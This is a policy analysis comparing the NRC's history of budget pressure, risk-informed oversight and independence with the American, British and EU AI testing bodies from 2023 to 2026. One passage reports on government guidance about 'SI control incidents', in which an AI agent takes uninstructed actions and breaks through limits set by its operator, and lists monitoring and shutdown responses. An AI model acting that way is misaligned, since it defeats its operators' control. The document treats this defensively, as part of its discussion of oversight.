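By the 1990s plant owners thought the NRC was punishing them for trivial faults. An industry-funded study by the consulting firm Towers Perrin reported in 1994 that the official rules kept plants safe but that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In its survey, 41% of plant employees reported retribution for not doing what the NRC had asked. *Near Death*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock, also lists deregulation as a source of tension. As electricity markets opened to competition, utilities had more reason to worry about costs.

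Watchdog groups thought the NRC was too lenient. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) took its title from an NRC official who had complained that the agency was leaving the industry "to regulate itself." After a scandal over refueling practices at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC began enforcing all its rules strictly. The agency's inspector general then faulted it for spending too much effort on minor rules.

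In June 1998 the Senate subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, led by the New Mexico Republican Pete Domenici, proposed cutting it drastically. The day before the full committee met, the NRC's chairman said in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Jackson 1998) that the proposal would eliminate over 700 of 2,934 jobs, about 24%. More than 500 of those jobs were in power plant oversight, which would lose nearly 40% of its staff. Later accounts differ on the size of the proposed cut, partly because some apply the 40% figure to the whole agency. Longstreth and colleagues describe it as a budget cut of one-third.

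The subcommittee had argued that France and Japan regulated their reactors with fewer people. Jackson answered that France had one national utility and three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs. She also warned that a weaker regulator would damage public confidence in nuclear energy, an argument aimed at the industry's supporters.

In July a subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works held its first oversight hearing on the NRC in over four years. The witnesses included a credit-rating firm and the industry's main lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, whose president named regulatory uncertainty as the industry's top business concern. Congress did not impose the full cut, but the NRC moved quickly. It suspended its old plant-rating system that autumn, tested a replacement at eight reactors, and introduced it everywhere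 in 2000 as the Reactor Oversight Process.

### Regulating by risk

The new process is "risk-informed," which means that the NRC judges a problem largely by how much it raises the chance of a serious accident. To estimate this, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core and calculate how often each would happen:

frequency of core damage = frequency of the first failure × probability that each safeguard then fails

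Suppose a leak happens once in 100 years and each of two cooling systems fails once in 100 times it is needed. A leak followed by the failure of both systems would damage the core with a frequency of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million per year. If an inspector discovers a fault that makes the second system fail one time in 10, the frequency rises to one in 100,000 per year. The fault therefore adds nine in a million per year.

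The NRC gives each problem a color according to the added risk. Green means less than one in a million per year, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. The fault in the example would be white and would lead to extra inspections. If a problem is green, the company can usually fix it under the routine inspections.

Multiplying the safeguards' failure probabilities gives an accurate estimate of accident risk only if the safeguards fail independently. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lighted candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up. The estimates also depend on good data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a backup system that was estimated to be highly reliable but was much less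 so in practice, and argues that the NRC was using risk studies to approve fewer tests and inspections. The NRC says it treats the estimates as one consideration among several.

Supporters of the reform consider it overdue. The NRC had officially encouraged risk assessment since 1995, three years before Domenici's threat. The NRC (1999) told Congress that outside interest had served to "reinforce, accelerate, and expand" its efforts. American plants had also become far more reliable, running more than 90% of the time by 2000 compared with just over 60% in the 1980s. The reform came too late to explain that improvement, but it was reasonable to ask whether more reliable plants still needed the same kind of supervision.

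Critics think Congress taught the NRC to go easy on the companies it regulated. San Onofre Safety's *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012) quotes David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, calling June 4, 1998, the day the agency "even stopped pretending to be an aggressive regulator." But Lochbaum also praised the new oversight process. These opinions are compatible, because the NRC could have adopted a better method and also learned that annoying its licensees was dangerous.

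### The hole at Davis-Besse

An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio soon tested both interpretations. In 2001, after operators of other plants had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel, the NRC wanted operators of at-risk plants to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until the plant's next refueling shutdown, in spring 2002. NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant but accepted a compromise date of February 16, 2002.

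When workers inspected the reactor's lid, they found that acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water inside. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling. The NRC later rated the problem red, its most serious safety rating.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had decided to wait largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. NRC leaders disputed this. The critics' account fits well with the staff's use of risk estimates to support the delay, and with the good marks the plant received under the new oversight process while the hole was growing.

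Davis-Besse shows that the NRC gave too much weight to a company's costs, but it is weaker evidence that Senator Domenici's 1998 threat to cut the agency's budget was the cause. The leak had probably begun in the mid-1990s, when the old rating system was still in use, and inspectors missed the signs under both that system and its replacement. POGO had also accused the NRC of giving in to the industry before Domenici made his threat.

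The NRC kept the plant closed for two years and required closer inspections of similar reactors. Congress also paid more attention. At a later U.S. Senate hearing, the chairman, a senator from the plant's state, said it was the fifth oversight hearing in six years.

The NRC grew from about 3,100 employees in 2005 to more than 4,000 in 2010 because it expected many new reactors. Then cheap natural gas made most of the projects unattractive, and the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011 led to another round of safety upgrades. As the work ran out, the NRC cut about 700 positions between 2014 and 2019, according to RadWaste Monitor. Domenici's subcommittee had proposed eliminating about that many at once.

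Congress can also stop the NRC from loosening its rules. SEJ's *NRC Drops Bid To Allow More Industry Self-Inspections* reports that the NRC gave up a plan to let companies do more of their own inspections after Democratic committee chairs in the House objected. The objections included language attached to the NRC's fiscal 2020 spending bill, so legislators again used the budget to influence the NRC, this time in favor of more inspection.

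### The case against caution

Many supporters of nuclear power think the NRC's caution has done harm. If a reactor is late or never built, a utility often burns coal or gas instead, and the air pollution kills people. The public would blame the NRC for an accident far more than it does for those deaths, so the agency's officials have a strong incentive to delay. Money spent on a tiny risk also can't go toward reducing a larger one. David Okrent, a former member of the reactor safeguards committee, said that anyone who doesn't pursue safety cost-effectively is "killing people." *Book Review*, a LessWrong article about Wellock's history of nuclear risk, opens with his remark.

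Devanney, a fierce critic of nuclear regulation, points out that almost all the American plants begun between 1964 and 1968 cost less than $2,000 per kilowatt in 2024 dollars, before interest. Costs rose steeply in the 1970s, when the rules and the licensing process were changing. The first reactor at the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania took six years to go from construction permit to operating license, and the second took 13.

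Critics also object to a rule requiring plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," even when doses are already below the legal limit. The NRC acknowledged in 2021 that it is generally impossible to tell whether very low doses cause any disease. Nuclear plants account for less than 0.1% of the average American's radiation exposure.

The argument is sound in principle, but it is hard to say how much of nuclear power's decline was the NRC's fault. Utilities stopped ordering plants in 1978, a year before Three Mile Island, as growth in demand slowed and financing and labor became more expensive. The revival of the 2000s failed mainly because gas was cheap. The NRC itself estimates that changing the radiation rule would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is trivial for an industry of this size. The evidence against slow and unpredictable licensing is stronger,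 since a company that has borrowed billions pays heavily for each year of delay.

Changing the rules can cause delays too. The NRC created a combined license for building and operating a reactor so that it would not demand changes after construction. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first to use the license, builders found that the design needed 180 changes, and each required a license amendment.

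### New instructions since 2024

Congress partly accepted the argument that nuclear regulation was too cautious when it passed the ADVANCE Act, which had support from both parties and became law on July 9, 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* describes the act as calling for more efficient licensing and regulation. The act required the NRC to say in its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the safe use of nuclear energy. The old statement described licensing and regulating radioactive materials to protect the public. In the new one, adopted in January 2025, the NRC says it protects public health by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment of civilian nuclear energy technologies." The statement still includes safety, but it also gives the NRC an official interest in deployment, which Congress had deliberately left out in 1974.

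President Trump went much further without new legislation. In February 2025 he ordered independent agencies to submit their rules for review by OIRA, the White House office that had delayed the EPA's rules under Reagan. The NRC used to publish draft rules early and revise them after hearing from companies and the public. Longstreth and colleagues report that it can no longer do this, and that people now have only 30 days to comment on a formal proposal.

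On May 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order accusing the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development." It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and required it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order enforces the licensing deadlines with caps on the fees the NRC can charge applicants, so a slow review can cost the agency money. It also called for layoffs outside reactor licensing and a smaller role for the safeguards committee.

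The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, and *Slaughter* has since made such dismissals much harder to challenge. After another commissioner resigned in July, the NRC had only the three members it needed for a quorum. *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026) reports that it was back to five by the end of the year. Three of the five have worked in the nuclear industry, compared with about a fifth of all commissioners since 1975. The new chairman, Ho Nieh, had also spent more than 20 years at the NRC and is the first chairman to have been a resident inspector there, so he is hard to describe as either an industry loyalist or an enemy of the agency.

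The NRC lost more than 500 of its roughly 2,800 employees during 2025, including its general counsel, its top career manager and many senior engineers. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found a net loss of about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026 and attributed most of it to voluntary retirements. The administration wants the NRC to approve reactors, so it has good reason to keep the experts who review them. But the NRC had barely used its new hiring and pay powers under the ADVANCE Act. In two years it awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 people and did not use its power to hire directly.

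The NRC has nevertheless worked quickly. It finished reviewing a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming nine months early. In March 2026, 21 months before the legal deadline, it completed a new licensing system for advanced reactors that Congress had requested in 2019. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The changes would apply to existing plants as well as new ones (Hale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The NRC also proposed more specific requirements to replace the rule on keeping radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

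Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), an NRC announcement from October, describes the first major reactor rule finalized under Trump's order. The rule lets companies support their applications with results from test reactors that the Energy and War Departments have authorized. The NRC must still judge the safety of each commercial design itself. But the Energy Department promotes nuclear power, so the rule brings promotion and regulation closer together than they have been for decades.

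In November the NRC announced a rule limiting the safeguards committee mainly to new designs and important safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change. The case for it is reasonable, because the law had required the committee to review even applications for familiar designs. Fermi 1, the reactor the committee warned about in 1956, was a new design, so the committee would still have reviewed it under the new rule.

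### Why the industry needs the NRC

Operators rely on the NRC for credibility as well as legal permission. A reactor takes decades to repay its cost, so investors want to know that its license will last. Federal law requires licensed plants to carry liability insurance and limits what they would owe after an accident. Insurers are unlikely to cover a reactor that no credible authority has inspected. People who live near the plant also have to tolerate it. American companies use the NRC's reputation to sell reactors abroad. The Energy Department or the Pentagon can authorize a demonstration reactor, but a company that wants to sell electricity commercially still needs an NRC license.

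Abolishing the NRC would also save taxpayers little. A 1990 law required it to recover at least 90% of its budget from fees, mostly paid by the companies it regulates, although Congress has since exempted some work. Even with this fee income, Congress decides each year how much the NRC can spend. The fees give companies a reason to want a smaller agency, because a lower budget would reduce what they pay. The cut proposed in 1998 would have saved money mainly for utilities. In its reply to appropriators that year, the NRC supported funding part of its work without fees, arguing that this would be fairer.

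The industry therefore has strong reasons to protect the NRC's existence but weaker ones to protect its independence. A license's value, like that of NIOSH's approval of a respirator, depends on trust, but investors and the public can't easily tell whether a review was thorough. They rely mostly on the NRC's reputation and the absence of accidents, so a license could keep its value for years after reviews got worse, while the company benefits from a faster decision immediately. Rita Baranwal, an executive at a reactor company, said in 2026 that working with the NRC "feels like a partnership." That might reflect better management, but a company would probably say the same about a regulator that had become too accommodating.

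The Nuclear Energy Institute has so far supported keeping the existing radiation rule for old plants and dropping it for new ones. Owners of existing plants might be expected to defend strict rules for newcomers instead, since an accident at one plant hurts them all. Start-ups have less to lose, and Longstreth and colleagues warn that a company close to bankruptcy may take larger risks to finish a demonstration reactor.

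Some of the strongest warnings about the NRC's independence come from people who want more reactors. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supports nuclear power, said that firing Hanson and placing DOGE staff at the NRC could undermine public support for the technology. Jackson made a similar argument in 1998. A commissioner who made that argument today would have less protection, and the industry may not notice the loss of independence until the next accident.

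## The American, British and European AI bodies, 2023 to 2026

The American and British testing bodies and the European Commission's AI Office all date from between November 2023 and February 2024. A company needs a license from the NRC to run a reactor, but it can release an AI model without the approval of the American or British body. Both test models by agreement with the developers. The European Commission has much stronger powers, because it can order a developer to hand over documents, open a model to inspection or take it off the market. The AI Office does most of that work.

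### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under President Biden, and placed it in NIST. No statute established it. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, and that August Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before release. A later Biden directive made it the government's "primary" contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, according to Axios.

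Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, backed a bill in 2024 to authorize the institute. Ted Cruz, who now chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, killed it, arguing that the Biden administration would use it to overregulate AI. The institute therefore entered Trump's second term with a small budget, a few cooperative companies and a legal basis that a commerce secretary could withdraw without asking Congress.

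In February 2025 NIST employees were expecting layoffs, particularly in the institute and in the office that subsidizes chip factories. Axios's unnamed sources said that Young and two other Republican senators, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran, objected to gutting NIST. Cruz's spokesman disagreed and described the institute as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" The same sources expected the administration to spare technical workers, which would have protected the institute's entire staff.

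That May, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* that the institute had "narrowly" escaped major cuts. The senators may have helped, or the administration may have wanted to keep people who could test AI models. Nobody involved has explained the decision publicly.

The name in that headline was never used. In early June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from the name. He did not seem to object to the work itself. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he had described a week earlier a place where a company could ask, "Is this a safe model?", and had promised that the government would not regulate. The center stayed in NIST. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation presented the change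 as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The second renaming had even less to do with the center than the first. In the fall of 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

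### What changed in the mission

The table compares the institute's tasks under Biden with the mission Lutnick announced in June 2025 and the one now on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

| Task | Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Industry's main government contact for testing and research | Same |
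| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus help with voluntary industry standards | Same |
| Labeling AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed | Not listed |
| Risks to test for | Emerging risks and known harms | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons | Same |
| Foreign models | Not a separate task | Capabilities, spread, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Same |
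| Work abroad | Cooperation on AI safety | Resisting foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards | Same |

Lutnick's version dropped content labeling and the broad concern with harm to the public. It kept voluntary testing, the core of the old institute's work, and added the study of Chinese and other foreign models. Its international role almost reversed. Under Biden, the institute had helped found a network of AI safety institutes in several countries. That network has since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation, and science," and the center's duties now include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

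Only the wording changed between June 2025 and late 2026. "AI" became "SI." The 2025 version named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner, while the current one refers only to "NIST staff." SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reproduced the 2025 version at the time.

The industry group around the center changed more. In May 2026 NIST renamed it from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its work to include helping people adopt AI and promoting American technology (ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026)).

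The center's current mission does not cover everything its staff do. None of its six points mentions AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, which was a central worry of the people who founded the institute. Yet in October 2026 the center helped write ten voluntary practices for that problem, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as coauthors. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers "SI control incidents," in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and breaks through limits its operator had set. It advises developers to monitor for unexpected activity, be able to shut the agent down, strengthen containment before restarting it, and notify the government.

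So the staff can still work on safety if they describe it as security and the government is worried enough to want it, but they can't count on that worry in a year without alarming events.

### The center in 2026

The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has also been acting director since then. Early reports suggested that a permanent director was weeks away, but the center still had none by November.

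The center also lost some of its freedom to publish. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration told the center to stop publishing assessments of AI models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials to object. He praised the center's reports on security flaws in Chinese models and asked that the administration, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Budd, 2026).

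The ban was either partial or temporary. On July 17 the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that a new Chinese model was about as capable as an American one released six months earlier. The staff also found that the Chinese model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. Later that month the American and British bodies jointly published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with a similar finding about its safeguards.

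Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The key findings on GLM-5.2 mention neither subject. Khanna (2026) pointed out that under Trump's own AI Action Plan of 2025, the center was supposed to study both and publish its evaluations "as appropriate." It is hard to see why an administration competing with China would stop publishing these findings, and it has given no reason.

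The Associated Press overstated the change in November when it described the center as having stopped publishing its research altogether (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)), since the center had published the July assessments and the October guidance. On November 24 the center also asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But advice on how to test models is less awkward for a government, and for an American developer, than test results are.

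The center has had the least influence on the decisions one might expect it to inform. On June 12 the Commerce Department, which houses the center, used a 2018 export control law to require a license for distributing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (Liccardo (2026)). The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities, but the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

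An executive order of June 2 had already directed three other agencies, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and to decide which models are powerful enough for the government to review. The center's mission covers only unclassified evaluations. Secrecy is reasonable for some of this work, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker. But it also means outside researchers may never see the tests that most influence policy.

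Democratic senators called the resulting system opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News (2026). Transformer mentions reports that the center would be "crucial" to developing voluntary standards, so its role may still grow.

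#### Reporting to the White House

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked people at the center to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff from retaliation, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money (ABC News).

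The second view has some merit. The center's position deep inside the Commerce Department did not protect Burns, and it left Fall with little say over the models his staff had tested. If the White House is going to make these decisions anyway, it is better that it hear from someone who has tested the model. But an informal arrangement gives the center no right to be heard, and outsiders cannot tell who saw a finding before publication or whether anyone blocked one. A published reporting line could have given the center the same influence with less suspicion.

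Congress still gives the center $10 million a year, the amount it set aside in 2024. The center also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. That brings this year's total to about $15 million, a third of it temporary. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Transformer describes the center's staff, who include the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

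According to NIST, the center has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government purchases it. An agency that relies on those evaluations would have a practical reason to want the center to continue.

### Britain's institute

The British institute began in April 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modeled on the group that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Its chairman reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with no statute of its own.

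The institute survived Labour's election victory in July 2024. That autumn Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said the government would legislate to make it an independent public body. The government has not done so. Kyle changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Kyle presented this as a clarification, telling Parliament that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on," which did not include freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). "Always" was an exaggeration, since the government's founding paper for the institute had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things it would test for. But the staff had put most of their effort into dangerous capabilities from early on, so they lost little through the change.

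They also gained a team that works with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In his statement, Kyle also kept the older concern, warning that some risks may come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. The American mission of June 2025 had nothing comparable.

Members of Parliament have asked whether the institute will get legal powers. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark answered a question about statutory powers without mentioning the institute, saying that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). When a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, praised the institute's research and again pointed to existing regulators. Neither minister promised or ruled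 out a statute.

The existing regulators can't easily do the institute's job. Data protection and competition regulators deal with products that companies are selling, whereas the institute often tests a general-purpose model before anyone knows what people will use it for. British law doesn't require developers to give the institute early access.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and dissolved the institute's parent ministry, but nobody proposed closing the institute. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet the UK government published on July 22, moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it more specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which includes the core of the old Cabinet Office.

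This brings the institute back near the prime minister, where it started. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in the same office to direct the government's AI strategy. Its chairman, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce's purpose is to spread AI through public services and increase economic growth, and the government again cited the vaccine group as a model. The government announced reporting lines for the Taskforce but not for the institute.

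Dunlop warns that the AI minister's responsibilities are now split between two departments, and that such reorganizations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, partly in lost productivity. The greater danger for the institute is probably that its work will conflict with its host department's. Officials who want hospitals and schools to adopt AI quickly will not welcome a report that a popular model is unsafe. There is no sign so far that they have interfered with such a report.

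### The two testing bodies compared

The British institute has far more money than the American center and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press puts the center's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, and Transformer puts British funding at almost six times the American level. The two ratios are consistent if Transformer included the loan, which would raise the American figure to $15 million. Britain therefore seems to spend between $80 million and $90 million a year.

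The difference shows in the published results. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies chose what to print and the center may have given them findings that neither side made public. Two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as before.

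The British staff also seem to have better access to decision makers. In July 2026, before Burnham's reorganization, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and with regulators. Its leadership is not entirely settled either, since the director appointed in September 2025 took the job on an interim basis. But the British government chose someone with relevant experience from its own intelligence agency, GCHQ, whereas the White House removed a qualified outsider within a week.

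Oddly, the United States has most of the leading AI developers but a smaller testing body than Britain. One reason is that Sunak made AI safety a personal project and gave the British task force £100 million before it had a settled purpose, while the American institute had to draw its budget from NIST's as Congress was dividing over AI. But the British institute depends even more on the companies' cooperation, because most of them are American. If the US government discouraged them from sharing models with foreign governments, British funding could not replace the lost access.

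### The European AI Office

The European AI Office is different because legislators wrote its main work into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by its own decision in January 2024. The European Parliament and the member states adopted the AI Act later that year. The act gave the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose AI models and requires it to entrust that work to the AI Office.

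That wording protects the function better than the organization. The act leaves the Commission free to arrange its own departments, so a future Commission could merge the office into another one, but it would still have to supervise the models. To end that duty, the Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the Parliament and a majority of member states would have to accept it, so no single hostile government or new minister could end it alone.

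Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, including keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could do little to a company that ignored these rules until its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

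The process usually starts with a request for documents. If the documents don't show whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The company must then provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can require the company to comply or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

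The American and British bodies depend on developers' willingness to cooperate, so they have a reason to avoid offending developers. A developer that wants to sell in Europe has to deal with the AI Office whether or not it likes the findings, though the largest developers have some bargaining power because they could withhold their newest models from Europe. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

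It is less certain whether the office has enough people for this. In 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff across five units. One unit works on the safety of general-purpose models and another on regulation and compliance. The others support research, innovation and beneficial uses of AI, so the total headcount overstates how many people can examine a frontier model. The Commission can hire outside testers, but it still needs staff who can judge their work.

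### Scoring the three bodies

The scores below rate each body on the four kinds of survival as of early December 2026. A 3 means the body has what it needs, a 2 that it has a significant weakness, a 1 that the weakness is severe, and a 0 that nothing is left. The scores are judgments, and they should not be added together, because a secure office can't make up for having no independence.

| | American center | British institute | European AI Office |
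|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | 3: still a separate unit of NIST | 3: moved whole when its ministry closed | 3: still a separate part of the Commission |
| Function | 2: still tests models, but other agencies lead the classified work | 3: kept its testing and added criminal misuse | 3: gained enforcement powers in August |
| Capacity | 1: skilled staff, little money, no permanent director | 3: the most money and a strong testing record | 2: many staff, but few who test models |
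| Independence | 1: limits on publishing and informal reporting to the White House | 2: no known interference, but close to an office that promotes AI | 2: legal powers, but under political leaders |

The low American score for capacity is the most debatable. The center was always small, and it ended 2025 in better condition than many science agencies did. But its appropriation is about the same as in 2024, while developers have released many more models and the models have become much harder to test. The administration has also kept most of the experts while taking closer control of what they publish. Bednar's reasoning implies that a president treats an agency this way when he wants to use it. The removal of Burns is evidence against this interpretation, since the center lost an expert, although the reported motive had more to do with his former employer than with testing.

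The organization scores don't measure how easily a government could close each body. The American center and the British institute both get a 3, though an executive decision could end either one. The AI Office has better legal protection for its work, but it faces more conflict than the other two between promoting a technology and regulating it, as the old Atomic Energy Commission did. Its enforcement staff answer to the same commissioner who has to explain why Europe is behind in AI.

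## What the precedents predict for the AI bodies

The US AI center has two weaknesses that helped to end other agencies. No statute protects it, and no company needs its permission for anything. But it costs little, its parent agency has a statute, and it has supporters in both parties and among the companies it tests. The precedents suggest a prediction for each of these features, and some of the predictions conflict.

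### Five features of the American center

In Lewis's data, agencies were more likely to be abolished if they lacked a statute, if one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, or if the president was from a different party than the founder's. The center faced all three conditions in 2025 and 2026 and survived, but even an agency with a 10% chance of ending each year has an 81% chance of lasting two years. The risk of abolition also tends to peak five years after an agency starts, which for the center is late 2028. If the center does end, it will most likely be through a reorganization that moves its staff elsewhere, because that needs no vote and lets officials say the work continues.

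The center's funding is safer than its legal position suggests because it sits inside NIST. Appropriators can probably fund it under NIST's broad statute, and closing it would save only about $10 million a year. Its appropriation will therefore probably stay near the present level unless NIST itself comes under attack, as GAO did in 2025. But NIST can't force the White House to accept a director for the center or to let the center publish.

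The third feature is support from the industry and both parties, and its effect depends on what the supporters use. AI companies benefit from private reports of flaws in their models and from having a single contact in the government, but they have less use for a public report that makes an American model look bad. At the occupational safety institute, services with well-known users came back months before much of the research did. Similarly, AI companies would probably do more to defend the testing agreements than the center's freedom to publish.

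Politicians in both parties want to read about Chinese models, and Congress keeps proposing security work for NIST. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for NIST to help companies stop foreign rivals from copying American models by training on their outputs. So the center's published assessments will probably remain mostly about Chinese models.

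The two new names predict very little. The health research agency's new name mattered less than its bargain with Congress, and the center's change of mission in 2025 was a similar bargain. Such a bargain binds only the people who made it, so the next president could ignore the one the center made with the Trump administration.

Finally, if the center closed, companies would still release their models on schedule. Nobody would have to ask Congress to reopen it, as the owners of a half-built reactor would if the NRC closed. This makes the center easy to neglect, but it also gives the center fewer enemies than a regulator would have.

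These predictions conflict over whether the center will survive. Its lack of a statute and a license suggests that it could disappear quietly, while its low cost and its allies suggest that nobody will bother to close it. The predictions conflict much less over its condition, because none of the five features would force a government to hire staff, appoint a lasting director or publish results. The center will most likely still exist at the end of 2028 with a modest budget, publishing testing methods and reports on Chinese models while other agencies run the most important tests of American models in secret.

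### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (Miller, *Balance of power latest*, 2026). CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates* (2026) estimated on November 8 that they would hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and around 256 of the 435 House seats, with two Senate contests and more than 20 House races still open. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so on those numbers Democrats would need 13 Republican senators and about 34 Republican representatives. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, which would require about six Republicans.

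In Lewis's model, the return of divided government roughly halves the center's hazard of abolition. (The model also adds a small, uncertain risk when the House majority differs from the one at the founding. Republicans held the House in November 2023, so a Democratic House counts as a change, although it is hardly a threat to the center. The model can't tell who an agency's friends are.)

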